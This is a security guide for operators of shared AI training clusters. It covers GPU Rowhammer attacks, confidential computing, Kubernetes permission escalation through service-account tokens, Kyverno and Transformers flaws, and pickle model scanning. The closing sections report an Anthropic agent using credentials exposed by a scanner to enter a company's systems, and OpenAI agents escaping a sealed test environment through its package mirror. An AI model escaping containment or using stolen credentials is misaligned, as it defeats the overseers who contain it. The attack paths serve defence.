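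GPU memory has a built-in defence that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours. Attackers evade it by also reading decoy rows, and earlier GPU attacks put as much effort into the decoys as into the rows used to cause bit flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which followed in August, reads those important rows up to 6.6 times as intensively. It produced as many as 377,552 flips per gigabyte on an A5000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer on an A6000. With that many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat ECC, which works on 16 bytes at a time.

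On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused roughly one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error kills every program on the card and leaves it unusable until someone resets it. Assuming a published average of 0.3 hours to bring back a cloud node, the attack would keep the node down an estimated 22.7% of the time. Within 18 hours, the card had also used up the spare rows in one bank and reported itself as eligible for replacement.

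They also gained root on the host with ECC on, after four days of searching for usable bit flips. Gaining control of memory then took less than two minutes. One route used three flips in the same 16 bytes, which ECC wrongly corrected without reporting an error, and it worked even with the IOMMU on. The other used two flips, which ECC does detect, but the GPU takes about ten milliseconds to stop the program. That was long enough for the attack to succeed on a host with the IOMMU off.

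In this test the attacker had the GPU to itself. Giving each tenant its own GPU protects one tenant's memory from another's bit flips, but a job in a container can still use its GPU to take over the node. Passing the GPU through to a virtual machine should help, because the attacker would then subvert the virtual machine's driver instead of the host's. The paper does not report testing this arrangement.

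| GPU | Bit flips found? | Takeover with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | Yes | Yes |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | Yes, with ECC off | Not tested; the cloud provider did not let customers switch ECC on |
| A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, mobile RTX 3080, Ada workstation cards | No | No flips to use |
| A30 | No | No flips to use |
| A100 | None with GPUHammer | GPUThor's published tests do not include it |
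| H100, H200, B200 | Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor reports a test | Not tested |

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a takeover with ECC on for all four workstation cards, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000. The absence of flips on other cards does not prove they are safe, because their built-in defences may differ and a different pattern of reads might still work. The A100 and later server chips can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it. Lin and colleagues argue that this would not stop the three-flip route, but an attacker would first need to flip bits on such a chip, which none of these papers demonstrates.

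NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), it recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, choosing data-centre GPUs where security matters most, monitoring memory errors, and reviewing which tenants share GPUs. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem. NVIDIA's claim that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit a host takeover is slightly overstated, given the three-flip result. The IOMMU is still worth enabling, because 26 of the 27 usable errors on the A6000 were two-flip errors, which the researchers turned into a takeover only with the IOMMU off.

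On cards where ECC is optional, turning it on reduces speed and usable memory. GPUHammer reports that the A6000 lost 3% to 10% of its machine-learning speed, up to 12% of its memory bandwidth and about 6.5% of its memory capacity. A 30-day training run would take roughly one to three days longer. These losses are worth accepting on a shared card, because ECC still stops the much easier attacks that came before GPUThor. Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction built into the memory chips turn it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

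The Next Web reports that the researchers will release their code on 15 November, so operators with the four affected cards have little time to act. None of those cards supports MIG, so the sensible course is to stop sharing them between tenants who don't trust each other and to keep strangers' containers off them.

### Confidential computing

A tenant may also want protection from the host itself, because the cloud provider's staff could misuse their access or an attacker could take over the node. Confidential computing lets a tenant use a machine without letting its operator read the tenant's code or data. It starts with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor can't obtain. AMD and Intel sell processors that can do this.

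The hypervisor assigns a GPU to that virtual machine, and the GPU enters a special mode that blocks the host from reading its memory. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU establish a shared key, which they use to encrypt weights and data whenever they cross the PCIe link. The H100 does not encrypt its memory. That memory sits in the same package as the chip, where it is hard to tap, and hardware access controls protect it.

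The tenant still needs evidence that all this is switched on. Attestation provides it in four steps:

1. The processor and the GPU each measure their firmware and settings, producing a short fingerprint.
2. Each signs its fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. A service the tenant trusts checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with known good values.
4. Only if they match does the tenant's key service release the key that decrypts the model.

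The fourth step matters most because if the key service releases the key without checking, an operator can start an ordinary virtual machine and collect the weights.

With attestation in place, root on the host no longer gives access to the virtual machine's memory, the GPU's memory or the contents of the traffic between them. If eight tenants have one GPU each, an attacker who compromises the host can still stop all eight jobs or delete their files, but he should not be able to read the other seven tenants' models. He can still see the size and timing of transfers, and Lin and colleagues cite research in which the channel between processor and GPU leaked data despite the protection. Confidential computing also does not protect against malicious code in the tenant's own software.

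It is less clear how well NVIDIA's confidential computing combines with MIG. The GPUHammer paper describes it as assigning one or more whole GPUs to a virtual machine, but NVIDIA advertises it on the MIG product page for individual instances on Hopper and Blackwell. A tenant offered a confidential MIG instance should check that the attestation covers that exact configuration, including the driver version.

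The slowdown depends on how much data crosses the PCIe link. In *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured an overhead below 7% for most typical language-model queries, falling close to zero for the largest models. Their company, Phala, sells confidential computing, but the pattern makes sense because a large model does a lot of arithmetic on the GPU for each word that crosses the link. Loading a model moves a lot of data for little computation, so encryption can slow it much more. If encryption cut the link from 50 to 5 gigabytes per second, loading 70 gigabytes would take 14 seconds instead of 1.4. This delay would matter for a server that restarts for each customer, but hardly at all for one that runs for weeks.

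Physical access is the main weakness. In October 2025, several groups showed that a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory could defeat the processor's side of the protection. The board in *Battering RAM*, by De Meulemeester and colleagues, cost about $50 and worked on the older DDR4 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked current DDR5 servers in *TEE.fail* with equipment costing under $1,000. They extracted Intel's attestation keys, which let them forge evidence that a machine was protected.

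That forgery also undermines the GPU's security, because a tenant relies on the processor's attestation to know that the virtual machine talking to the GPU is genuine. *TEE.fail* did not break NVIDIA's chip, but if the processor's evidence is false, the tenant may hand the decryption key to a machine with no protection at all. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their products' defenses. Confidential computing therefore protects well against remote attackers and administrators who have only software access, but poorly against a technician who can open the server.

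### Cleaning a GPU before the next tenant

A reassigned GPU can carry data, settings and firmware from one tenant to the next. Clearing the main memory removes most of the data, but LeftoverLocals showed that scratch memory inside the chip needs clearing too. The operator should end every process that uses the GPU, reset the device, and then check for leftover data by writing a known pattern as one tenant and looking for it as another.

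A reset affects the whole GPU, so when one of seven MIG tenants leaves, the operator can't reset the chip without stopping the other six. The operator instead has to destroy the departing tenant's instance and clear its memory while the rest of the chip keeps running. Operators who want a full reset after every tenant have to give each tenant a whole GPU.

On Ampere GPUs, the ECC and MIG modes persist across restarts until someone changes them, according to NVIDIA's guide. The GPUHammer paper reports that Amazon and Google let customers' virtual machines turn ECC off. A customer could do this for speed, or maliciously, and leave the next tenant with an unprotected card. The clean-up routine should therefore set both modes every time it runs. It should also check the record of failed memory rows and retire any card that has run out of spare rows.

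Firmware is a small program stored on the card itself, so clearing memory or reinstalling the node does not remove it. Current NVIDIA GPUs accept only firmware with a valid signature, so a tenant probably cannot install their own, but they may be able to reinstall an older signed version with a known flaw. The operator should check the firmware's version and fingerprint against an approved list, and attestation can provide signed evidence of both.

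It matters where these checks run, because a tenant who had the whole node may have altered its operating system, and any tool running there could then report whatever the tenant wanted. The server's management controller can query the GPU without going through that operating system. If the controller's firmware might have changed, the operator has to verify the firmware before relying on the controller.

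## Limiting what people and jobs are allowed to do

An attacker with a valid password can read whatever that account may read, without escaping from a container or flipping bits in a GPU's memory. An operator can reduce the damage by giving every person and job its own identity, granting each one narrow permissions, replacing stored keys with credentials that expire, and requiring a second person for the most serious actions. Granting narrow permissions is the hardest of these, because an account can often do much more than is apparent from its list of permissions.

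### An identity for every person and job

Kubernetes keeps no list of human users and relies on certificates or an outside login service to identify them. Programs use service accounts, which belong to a namespace. Every pod runs under a service account, and Kubernetes assigns the one called `default` if the pod's author doesn't choose another. A team that never creates other accounts therefore runs its notebooks, training jobs and model servers under one identity. If someone gives `default` an extra permission to make one job work, everything else running under that account gets it too.

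Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for securing containerized AI applications* (2026) recommends a dedicated service account for each AI application, and Google Cloud recommends one for each AI agent. Separate accounts let the operator see which job made a request and cut off that job alone. If 200 jobs share one storage key, the log shows the same name for every download. Replacing the key interrupts all 200 jobs, so teams have a strong reason to leave it in place even after it leaks.

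A notebook may have its own identity and still have too many rights. Many platforms start it with its owner's login, so she can read datasets, submit jobs and download models without logging in again. Any package she imports gets the same rights. Slurm jobs have the same problem, because each one runs as the user who submitted it and can open every file she can. A notebook should run under a service account that can only read the current project's data and submit jobs. The owner should log in separately, outside the notebook, to do anything more, such as downloading finished weights.

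### How RBAC grants permissions

Kubernetes RBAC uses roles and bindings. A role lists actions, such as reading or creating, and the types of object they apply to. A binding gives the role to a person, a group or a service account. This role allows its holder to create pods in the namespace `vision` and nothing else:

```
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: pod-creator
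  namespace: vision
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs: ["create"]
```

A Role applies in one namespace, while a ClusterRole can apply in all of them or, if an administrator binds it that way, in just one. Like network policies, RBAC rules can only allow access, so an account's permissions are the sum of what all its bindings grant. Removing one binding doesn't take away a right that another also grants.

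Several permissions give their holder more than their names suggest. (A Secret, in the table below, is a Kubernetes object that holds a password, key or token.)

| Permission | What it also gives |
|---|---|
| Create pods | Use of every service account, Secret and storage claim in the namespace |
| Create jobs or deployments | The same, because a controller creates the pods |
| Run commands in existing pods | Those pods' data and credentials |
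| List Secrets | Their contents as well as their names |
| Create tokens for a service account | Everything that account may do |
| Impersonate a user | Everything that user may do |
| A wildcard (`*`) for object types | Rights over types that future software will add |

Kubernetes normally lets a user who can write roles add a permission to a role only if she already has that permission, which blocks one way to gain more power. It makes no such check on the service account that a pod uses.

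### What a data scientist who can only create pods can reach

Suppose a data scientist has only the role above. The namespace `vision` also contains a service account called `pipeline-runner`, which a workflow tool uses to start jobs for several teams. The tool needed passwords from a few other namespaces, so whoever installed it let the account read Secrets across the whole cluster.

The scientist may not list Secrets, but she can still read them by running a pod under a service account that can. Whoever creates a pod chooses its service account by naming it in the pod's description. If she names `pipeline-runner`, the kubelet puts that account's token in the pod's files. Her program can then use the token to read every Secret in the cluster through the API server and save them to storage she can open. An operator who checks her permissions with `kubectl auth can-i` will find nothing wrong,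 because the command correctly reports that she may not list Secrets.

```
scientist                →  pods in vision
pods in vision           →  pipeline-runner's token
pipeline-runner's token  →  Secrets in every namespace
```

One of those Secrets may hold a storage credential for another team's weights or an administrator's token.

It is easiest to look for such paths backwards:

1. Choose the permissions that would do the most harm, such as reading Secrets across the cluster or changing roles.
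2. List the service accounts that have them.
3. For each account, list everyone who can create pods in its namespace, including through jobs, notebooks or a training service.
4. Compare that list with the people who are supposed to have the permission.

KubeHound, an open-source tool from the monitoring company Datadog, draws these paths automatically. Security testers can also run Peirates, which explores a cluster from inside a pod. Unit 42 reports that criminal groups have used it too.

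To remove this path, the operator should create a replacement for `pipeline-runner` in a namespace where only administrators can create pods, then delete the original. A pod can use only the service accounts in its own namespace, so the scientist's pods can't use the new one. The new account should be able to read only the Secrets the tool needs, which limits the damage if an attacker takes over the tool. Finally, the operator should try to create a pod under the old account with the scientist's login. The API server should reject the request.

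Alibaba Cloud also recommends that operators stop Kubernetes from mounting tokens automatically. This is good advice for jobs that never contact the API server, but it would not have closed this path, because a pod's author can turn mounting back on.

Pipeline services often give users indirect access to permissions they don't hold, because these services work for many teams at once. If a service runs every step under its own account, anyone who can submit a pipeline can use that account's permissions, even if the account is in a protected namespace. The service should instead run each step under an account that belongs to the submitting team.

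### Token theft at a cryptocurrency exchange

Attackers took a similar route in mid-2025, when they stole millions from a cryptocurrency exchange. Unit 42 links the theft to Slow Pisces, a North Korean state-sponsored group. The attackers used a targeted phishing message to get into a developer's workstation, then used the developer's open cloud session to start a pod in the production cluster. The pod was meant to expose a service-account token.

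The token belonged to the exchange's system for automatically testing and deploying software, whose account had broad permissions. The attackers used the token to list Secrets and put a backdoor in a production pod. They then moved into the exchange's cloud account and reached its financial systems.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes a very similar theft in 2025 by a group it calls UNC4899, which The Hacker News lists as another name for Slow Pisces. This may be the same incident, although some details differ. In Google Cloud's version, the attackers changed the deployment system's configuration so that it wrote its tokens to the logs. They also found a database password in a pod's environment variables and used it to reset the passwords on several high-value accounts. In both versions, the attackers relied on a deployment account with far more permissions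 than most of its work required.

In its April 2026 report, Unit 42 found signs of possible token theft in 22% of cloud environments in 2025 and reported a 282% rise in attacks on Kubernetes over the year. The rise is measured in alerts, which went from 122,465 in 2024 to 467,658 in 2025. December accounted for 59% of the 2025 alerts because attackers were exploiting React2Shell, a new flaw in popular web software.

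| Months compared | Rise from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Whole year | 282% |
| Without December | 70% |
| February to November | 138% |

The last row also leaves out January, because January 2024 was unusually busy. All these alerts come from customers of Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, and just 50 customers produced nearly all of the 2025 alerts. Token theft probably did increase, but the 282% increase reflects one month more than the overall trend.

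### Admission control

RBAC can allow the scientist to create pods, but it can't limit her to pods that use a particular service account, because it doesn't check a pod's settings. Admission controllers can check those settings. After a request to create or change something passes the permission check, the API server sends it through a series of these controllers. The first ones can alter the request, for example by filling in a missing setting, and the later ones can only accept or reject it. If none rejects it, the API server saves the object.

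Admission control doesn't check requests to read data, so it can't stop someone with a stolen token from listing Secrets. Adding a rule also doesn't stop pods that are already running.

The Pod Security Standards work through an admission controller that comes with Kubernetes. Operators can add short rules of their own for the API server to evaluate. This condition allows only two service accounts:

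```
object.spec.serviceAccountName in ["notebook", "training"]
```

The rule should cover every pod in the namespace, whoever creates it. If it covered only pods that people create directly, the scientist could get around it by submitting a job, because the job controller would create the pod under its own account.

For more complicated rules, operators install a policy engine, a separate program that the API server calls to check requests. Alibaba Cloud recommends Gatekeeper, and Kyverno is a popular alternative. The operator has to decide what happens if the engine stops responding. The API server can either reject every request the engine should have checked, which may stop new jobs from starting, or let them through unchecked. Rejecting them is safer for rules that keep tenants apart, but then the operator should run several copies of the engine.

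### Borrowing Kyverno's permissions

Policy engines such as Kyverno need broad permissions to work, and in 2026 researchers repeatedly found ways for tenants to use Kyverno's permissions. Orca Security explains that only cluster administrators can write Kyverno policies that apply to the whole cluster, but they can let a namespace's administrators write policies for that namespace.

Such a policy may depend on information stored elsewhere, like a list of approved images. Kyverno can fetch this from the API server using its own service account. If the policy belongs to a namespace, Kyverno is supposed to check first that the requested address is in the same namespace.

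Cohen, a security researcher at the internet company Akamai, found a way around that check, a flaw listed as GHSA-pcx2-xcq4-65vf. The code that checked the address and the code that sent the request interpreted the address differently, so a tenant could write one that passed the check but returned data from the whole cluster.

Cohen demonstrated this with a user who had access to one namespace. `kubectl auth can-i` showed that the user could not read configuration data in `kube-system`, the namespace for the cluster's core components. The user then wrote a policy that always rejected requests, and Kyverno included the forbidden data in its rejection message. This made Kyverno a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its broad permissions for someone who has few. The cluster's access rules were correct and the API server enforced them, but the request came from Kyverno, which had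 permission to read the data.

Cohen gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10.0 and says that 4% of enterprise networks in Akamai's data were running vulnerable versions. Nirmata (2026), the company that created Kyverno, rates it High, one level below Critical. The risk to a given cluster depends on what Kyverno's account can read. In a discussion of an earlier flaw, Bugwadia (2026) wrote in *Kyverno Security Advisory* that the default installation cannot read Secrets, but that operators often give Kyverno more access. Cohen's demonstration took ordinary configuration data, not a Secret.

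Upgrading to version 1.19.2 fixes this flaw, but it was at least the fourth of its kind that year.

| Flaw | What a tenant could make Kyverno do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22039 | Read data in other namespaces | 1.15.3 and 1.16.3 |
| CVE-2026-4789 | Send web requests to internal services | 1.18, which turns the feature off by default |
| CVE-2026-54523 | Create objects in any namespace | 1.18.2 |
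| GHSA-pcx2-xcq4-65vf | Read data in other namespaces, despite the first fix | 1.19.2 |

The third flaw was in version 1.18, the release that fixed the second. Sharma (2026) explains in *Critical Kyverno Vulnerability* that a tenant could have used this flaw to become a cluster administrator. Nirmata's own build of 9 October 2026 fixed Cohen's flaw and six others that Nirmata rated Critical. Five of those six let a tenant's policy reach outside its namespace.

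Given this record, operators should expect more such flaws and stop tenants from writing Kyverno policies at all. Sharma advises treating the right to create the policy type involved in the third flaw as close to full cluster administration, and the other types warrant the same caution. According to Bugwadia, Kyverno gives this right to namespace administrators by default, but an installation setting removes it. Tenants can then ask the platform team for the rules they need. Simple rules can instead go into Kubernetes' built-in system, which runs inside the API server and doesn't give tenants another account whose permissions they could use.

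### Replacing stored keys with short-lived credentials

A cloud access key stored in a script or an environment variable works until someone replaces it, and it often works from any computer. If a credential expires after an hour, a thief has to use it quickly or steal another.

Kubernetes used to create a permanent token for every service account. Since version 1.24, the kubelet has instead requested a separate token for each pod and renewed it about every hour. The token stops working when the pod ends. By default, however, the API server accepts automatically mounted tokens for up to a year, so that older programs that read the token only once keep working. A token stolen from a month-long training job could therefore work until the job ends. The operator can turn off this longer lifetime after checking that the cluster's programs reload their tokens, and should delete any permanent tokens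 left from older versions.

Cloud workload identity does the same for access to storage and other cloud services:

1. The cluster signs a token that names the pod's service account.
2. The pod sends this token to the cloud's identity service.
3. The identity service checks the signature and looks up what that service account may do in the cloud.
4. It returns a cloud credential that typically lasts about an hour.

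The container image, the notebook and the cluster's Secrets then contain no cloud key for a thief to find.

Workload identity also helps when registry permissions and storage permissions differ, as they did for the model registry whose bucket had other readers. The operator can let only the registry's service account read the bucket, and the registry can give each approved user a short-lived link to one model. Someone who loses access to the registry can then read from the bucket only through links that have not yet expired.

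Short-lived credentials don't help much against an attacker who is still running code in the pod, because they can keep requesting new ones. In the UNC4899 case, the attackers installed a backdoor partly to get around the token's expiry, according to Google Cloud.

Short-lived credentials also don't limit what a broad role can do. Google Cloud describes another 2025 attack, by a group it calls UNC6426, that began when a malicious package stole a developer's GitHub token. The victim's deployment system used short-lived credentials to access Amazon's cloud, AWS, and the attackers used that system to get credentials of their own. The deployment role could create other roles, so they created one with full administrator rights. They then copied files from the company's storage and destroyed production machines. They went from the stolen token to full control of the AWS account in less than 72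 hours.

### Blocking the metadata service

A machine in the cloud can get information about itself by sending a web request to a metadata service at a fixed address, usually 169.254.169.254. The service also provides credentials for the machine's own cloud identity, so that its software doesn't have to store a key. Requests from a pod go out through the machine it runs on, so any pod can get the machine's credentials unless the operator blocks those requests.

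A node's identity may be able to download every team's container images and sometimes read their storage too. A job running on that node could then do the same, even if it has no cloud permissions of its own.

| Protection | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Google's workload identity | A program on the node intercepts pods' requests and returns credentials for the pod, not the node | Pods with host networking |
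| AWS session tokens with a hop limit of 1 | The caller must first get a session token, and the reply containing it can't travel the extra network step to a pod | Pods with host networking |
| Network policy | Blocks the pod's traffic to the metadata address | Pods with host networking |
| Narrow node identity | Gives the node only the permissions it needs to run | The few permissions that remain |

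The AWS protection works only if the operator also turns off the older version of the service, which requires no session token. A network policy that allows traffic to every outside address also allows traffic to the metadata address unless the operator excludes it. Operators should restrict the permissions of the node's identity whichever other protection they use, because this limits what a pod can do if it still reaches the metadata service. They can test the protections by requesting credentials from inside an ordinary pod.

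A pod that can't reach the metadata service directly may still be able to reach it through another program. CERT/CC's *Kyverno is vulnerable to server-side request forgery (SSRF)* (2026), which covers the second flaw in the table of Kyverno flaws, warns that a tenant's policy could make Kyverno send requests to cloud metadata services and return the responses. It recommends blocking metadata addresses and denying Kyverno's outgoing traffic by default. In April, Kyverno (2026) announced that version 1.18 would block those addresses unless an administrator allowed them.

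### Requiring a second person

Suppose 30 engineers can each read an organisation's best weights, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of losing her account to an attacker. The chance that an attacker gets at least one account in a year is then 45%. Reducing the number of engineers to three cuts that to about 6%. Requiring two people for each export helps further, because an attacker must then take over a second account or deceive its owner, and a dishonest employee would need an accomplice.

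After describing the UNC6426 attack, Google Cloud recommends replacing permanent permission to make high-risk infrastructure changes with temporary permission that a second person must approve. Operators can protect weights in the same way, giving no one permanent permission to read them. An engineer who needs to export a model submits a request that names the file, the destination and the reason. After a colleague approves it, an export service copies that file to that destination and nowhere else. In May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among its security measures, along with limits on outgoing data.

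The operator can keep the production configuration in a code repository and require a colleague to review each change before the deployment system applies it. Engineers then don't need permission to edit production directly, but the deployment system does, so its account needs the same protection as an administrator's. The attackers at the cryptocurrency exchange stole the token of such an account.

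A cluster administrator could also bypass the approval by starting a pod under the export service's account, much as the data scientist did with `pipeline-runner`. Administrators should therefore use ordinary accounts for daily work and get full rights only after a colleague approves, for an hour or so at a time. A second person must also approve changes to the approval rules. The login service is harder to secure, because anyone who runs it may be able to create a second user and approve their own request.

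Approvals also take time and attention. Someone who receives dozens of requests a day will start approving them without reading them, so the rule should cover only a few actions. Model servers have to load weights without waiting for approval, under service accounts that no person can use. Operators usually keep an emergency administrator account for outages that happen when no approver is awake. This account should work even if the login service is down and should alert the security team whenever someone uses it.

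## Checking and patching the software, models and data that run

Permissions and approvals control who may start a job, but not what is inside the container images, Python packages, model files and datasets it uses. Any of these can carry an attacker's program into a cluster that outsiders cannot reach directly.

### How a data file runs code

An image contains programs, and a package can run code as soon as someone installs it. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes a self-spreading attack in 2026 that compromised more than 170 packages. Many model files can also run code when someone loads them because they use a format called pickle, even though people think of them as data.

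Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions import a Python function and call it, and the format doesn't limit which function. A pickle file of model weights can therefore start a program while it loads. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files in March 2025.

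Some repositories also include ordinary Python code, because a model with an unusual design may need functions that the standard libraries lack. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, is supposed to run such code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option.

Many datasets include a configuration file that specifies where the data are and how to read them. If the loading software follows that file without enough restrictions, whoever wrote the file can make the software read private files or run code. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset.

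### Safer formats and stricter loaders

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file lists the name, size and position of each array of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader only copies the numbers into memory, so a file cannot make it call a function.

For models available only as pickle files, PyTorch has a "weights-only" loader, the default since version 2.6, which allows a short list of functions and refuses any file that needs others. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 15.4% had at least one model this loader would refuse. The developers of flair, a language-processing library, switched the protection off to make their own models load, so anyone who uses flair loses it without having chosen to.

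Kellas and colleagues built an alternative loader that reads a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, then allows only those. It loaded 201 of 252 harmless models, compared with 157 for PyTorch's loader. Both loaders blocked all 84 malicious models.

A model file can run code when loaded even if its format looks like data. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools that describe a model's structure in plain text. Their loaders turn that text back into Python objects, and an attacker could choose objects that ran code. Google's security team told the researchers that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code."

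### CVE-2026-4372

Safetensors protects only the weights. A model repository also has a `config.json` file, which lists settings such as the number of layers. In early 2026, researchers at Pluto Security found that this file alone could make Transformers run an attacker's code.

The library copied every field in the file into its own settings, including internal ones that a downloaded file should never control. One of them, `_attn_implementation_internal`, could name another repository, and the library would fetch and run code from it. In another failure of complete mediation, the check for `trust_remote_code` did not cover this path, so a user who had refused remote code would run it anyway and see no warning.

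The flaw's official record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security says the flaw affects only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only when the optional `kernels` package is installed. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security traced the flaw to a change made in August 2025. Whichever range is right, operators should upgrade to 5.3.0 or later, and they can search their stored configuration files for the `_attn_implementation_internal` field.

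Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels` in the same period. The smaller number is a better guide to how many installations were at risk, though it also includes repeat downloads by automated systems. CISA assessed the flaw on 26 May and noted no known exploitation.

The slow disclosure is more worrying. Pluto Security reported the flaw on 23 February, and Hugging Face quickly released a fix on 4 March. But the release notes listed a "security vulnerability" among routine changes without giving its severity, and the public record did not appear until 24 May, 81 days after the fix. By then vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly downloads. An operator who patches only when a scanner reports a CVE number would have remained vulnerable for those 81 days, while an attacker could have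 studied the fix in the public code from the start of March.

Other researchers have found similar gaps. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, a library for image and video models. Diffusers checked a repository in one request and downloaded it in another, so code that was missing from the first could arrive with the second. Version 0.38.0 fixed all three flaws. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) describes a milder flaw in Transformers. Up to version 5.8.1, the library saved a repository's code to disk before asking for consent, but did not run it. PyTorch's weights-only loader had a bypass in April 2025, with a severity of 9.8.

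Users should still refuse remote code, since this blocks the easiest attacks. But after this many bypasses, operators should assume that loading a stranger's model may run the stranger's code, whatever loading options are set.

### What scanners miss

Hugging Face and other hubs scan uploaded models for malicious code. Most scanners compare the functions in a pickle file with a list of dangerous ones, while a few load the file and watch what it does. Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners and two restricted loaders. In *ShadowPickle* (2026), Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun then tested five tools on a new kind of malicious file.

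| Tool | Missed, of 84 malicious (2025) | Wrongly blocked, of 252 harmless (2025) | Missed, of 3,000 malicious (2026) | Wrongly blocked, of 3,000 harmless (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Not tested | Not tested | 3,000 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 3,000 | 0 |
| ModelTracer, which runs the file | 40 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| Fickling | Not tested | Not tested | 0 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 0 | 95 | 961 | 54 |
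| PickleBall | 0 | 51 | Not tested | Not tested |

PickleScan and ModelScan recognise known attacks. Each caught 84 of 85 malicious files that other researchers had already collected, but both missed every new one. Fickling caught every malicious file, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless models, so a busy team would soon stop reading its warnings.

Pradhan and colleagues made the 3,000 malicious files by putting three techniques, with 20 payloads each, into ordinary models, so a tool tends to catch nearly all the files that use a technique or nearly none. PyTorch's loader stopped every file that used either of two techniques, but only 39 of the 1,000 that used the third, which relied on an altered copy of a Python module that the loader allows. The researchers suggest that loaders check for such alterations first. Operators can also load models only from a fixed, known image.

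A clean scan result may only mean that the scanner can't read the file. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two malicious Skops files to Hugging Face several weeks after the flaws became public. None of the site's scanners supported the format, and the site labelled both files "Safe". In the same study, 39 of 53 practitioners said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners.

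A scanner's warning is a good reason to reject a file, but passing a scan is weak evidence that a file is safe. Scanners that run files also need to be isolated. SC Media describes a package that an Anthropic agent published during a security test in 2026. A security company's scanner installed the package and exposed credentials, which the agent then used to get into the company's systems.

### Approving files before a job uses them

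An operator can open each untrusted model once, in a place where its code can do little harm, and give users a converted copy:

1. A download service fetches one exact version of the repository without opening any file in it.
2. A microVM with no credentials and no network loads the model and saves the weights as safetensors.
3. A program outside the microVM checks that the result really is safetensors, and writes a new configuration file containing only the fields it expects.
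4. The registry stores both files with their digests, and the operator destroys the microVM.

Any malicious code in the original runs in step 2, where there is nothing for it to steal. It could damage the converted weights, but it couldn't add executable code to them. Conversion can't show whether the original author trained the model to misbehave.

The digests in step 4 are computed from a file's contents, so changing one byte changes the digest. A publisher can attach a tag, such as `latest` or `v2`, to different contents at any time. Jobs should therefore request images by digest and model repositories by the identifier of one exact version. Requesting an exact version should also close the Diffusers flaw that depended on someone changing the repository between two requests.

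A digest shows that a file hasn't changed since someone approved it, but not who made it. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file. Provenance is a signed record of the source code and build system that produced the file. An admission controller can check all of these before a pod starts, and reject any image that is identified by a tag instead of a digest or lacks a signature from an approved builder.

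Admission control checks only the images in the pod's description, not the packages or models that a script downloads later. The egress rules therefore have to send those downloads through the operator's own mirror and registry.

| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Code in the weights file | Code elsewhere in the repository |
| Refusing remote code | Code that the library knows it is loading | Flaws in the library's check |
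| Scanner | Attacks similar to known ones | New techniques and unsupported formats |
| Digest | Changes after approval | A file that was malicious from the start |
| Signature and provenance | Files from unapproved builders | A malicious file from an approved builder |
| Isolated conversion | Theft by code that runs during loading | Weights that someone trained to misbehave |

The signature row matters because attackers target publishers' build systems. An attacker who controls one can often get a genuine signature and an accurate provenance record for a malicious release.

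### The package mirror as a privileged system

An internal mirror keeps jobs off the internet and can also delay new releases. The Anthropic agent's package was available on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. A mirror that held new releases for three days would never have served it. Urgent security fixes need to bypass the delay, with a person checking each one.

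Every job installs packages from the mirror, so an attacker who takes it over may be able to put code into every new job and send data out through the mirror's internet connection. Few other services on a platform would give an attacker that much access, but operators often treat the mirror as an ordinary file server.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a sealed test environment through its package service, which ran JFrog's Artifactory. *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this service was the environment's only network path. OpenAI reported that the agents first compromised the service in early July, causing an outage, and then escaped through a separate, previously unknown flaw.

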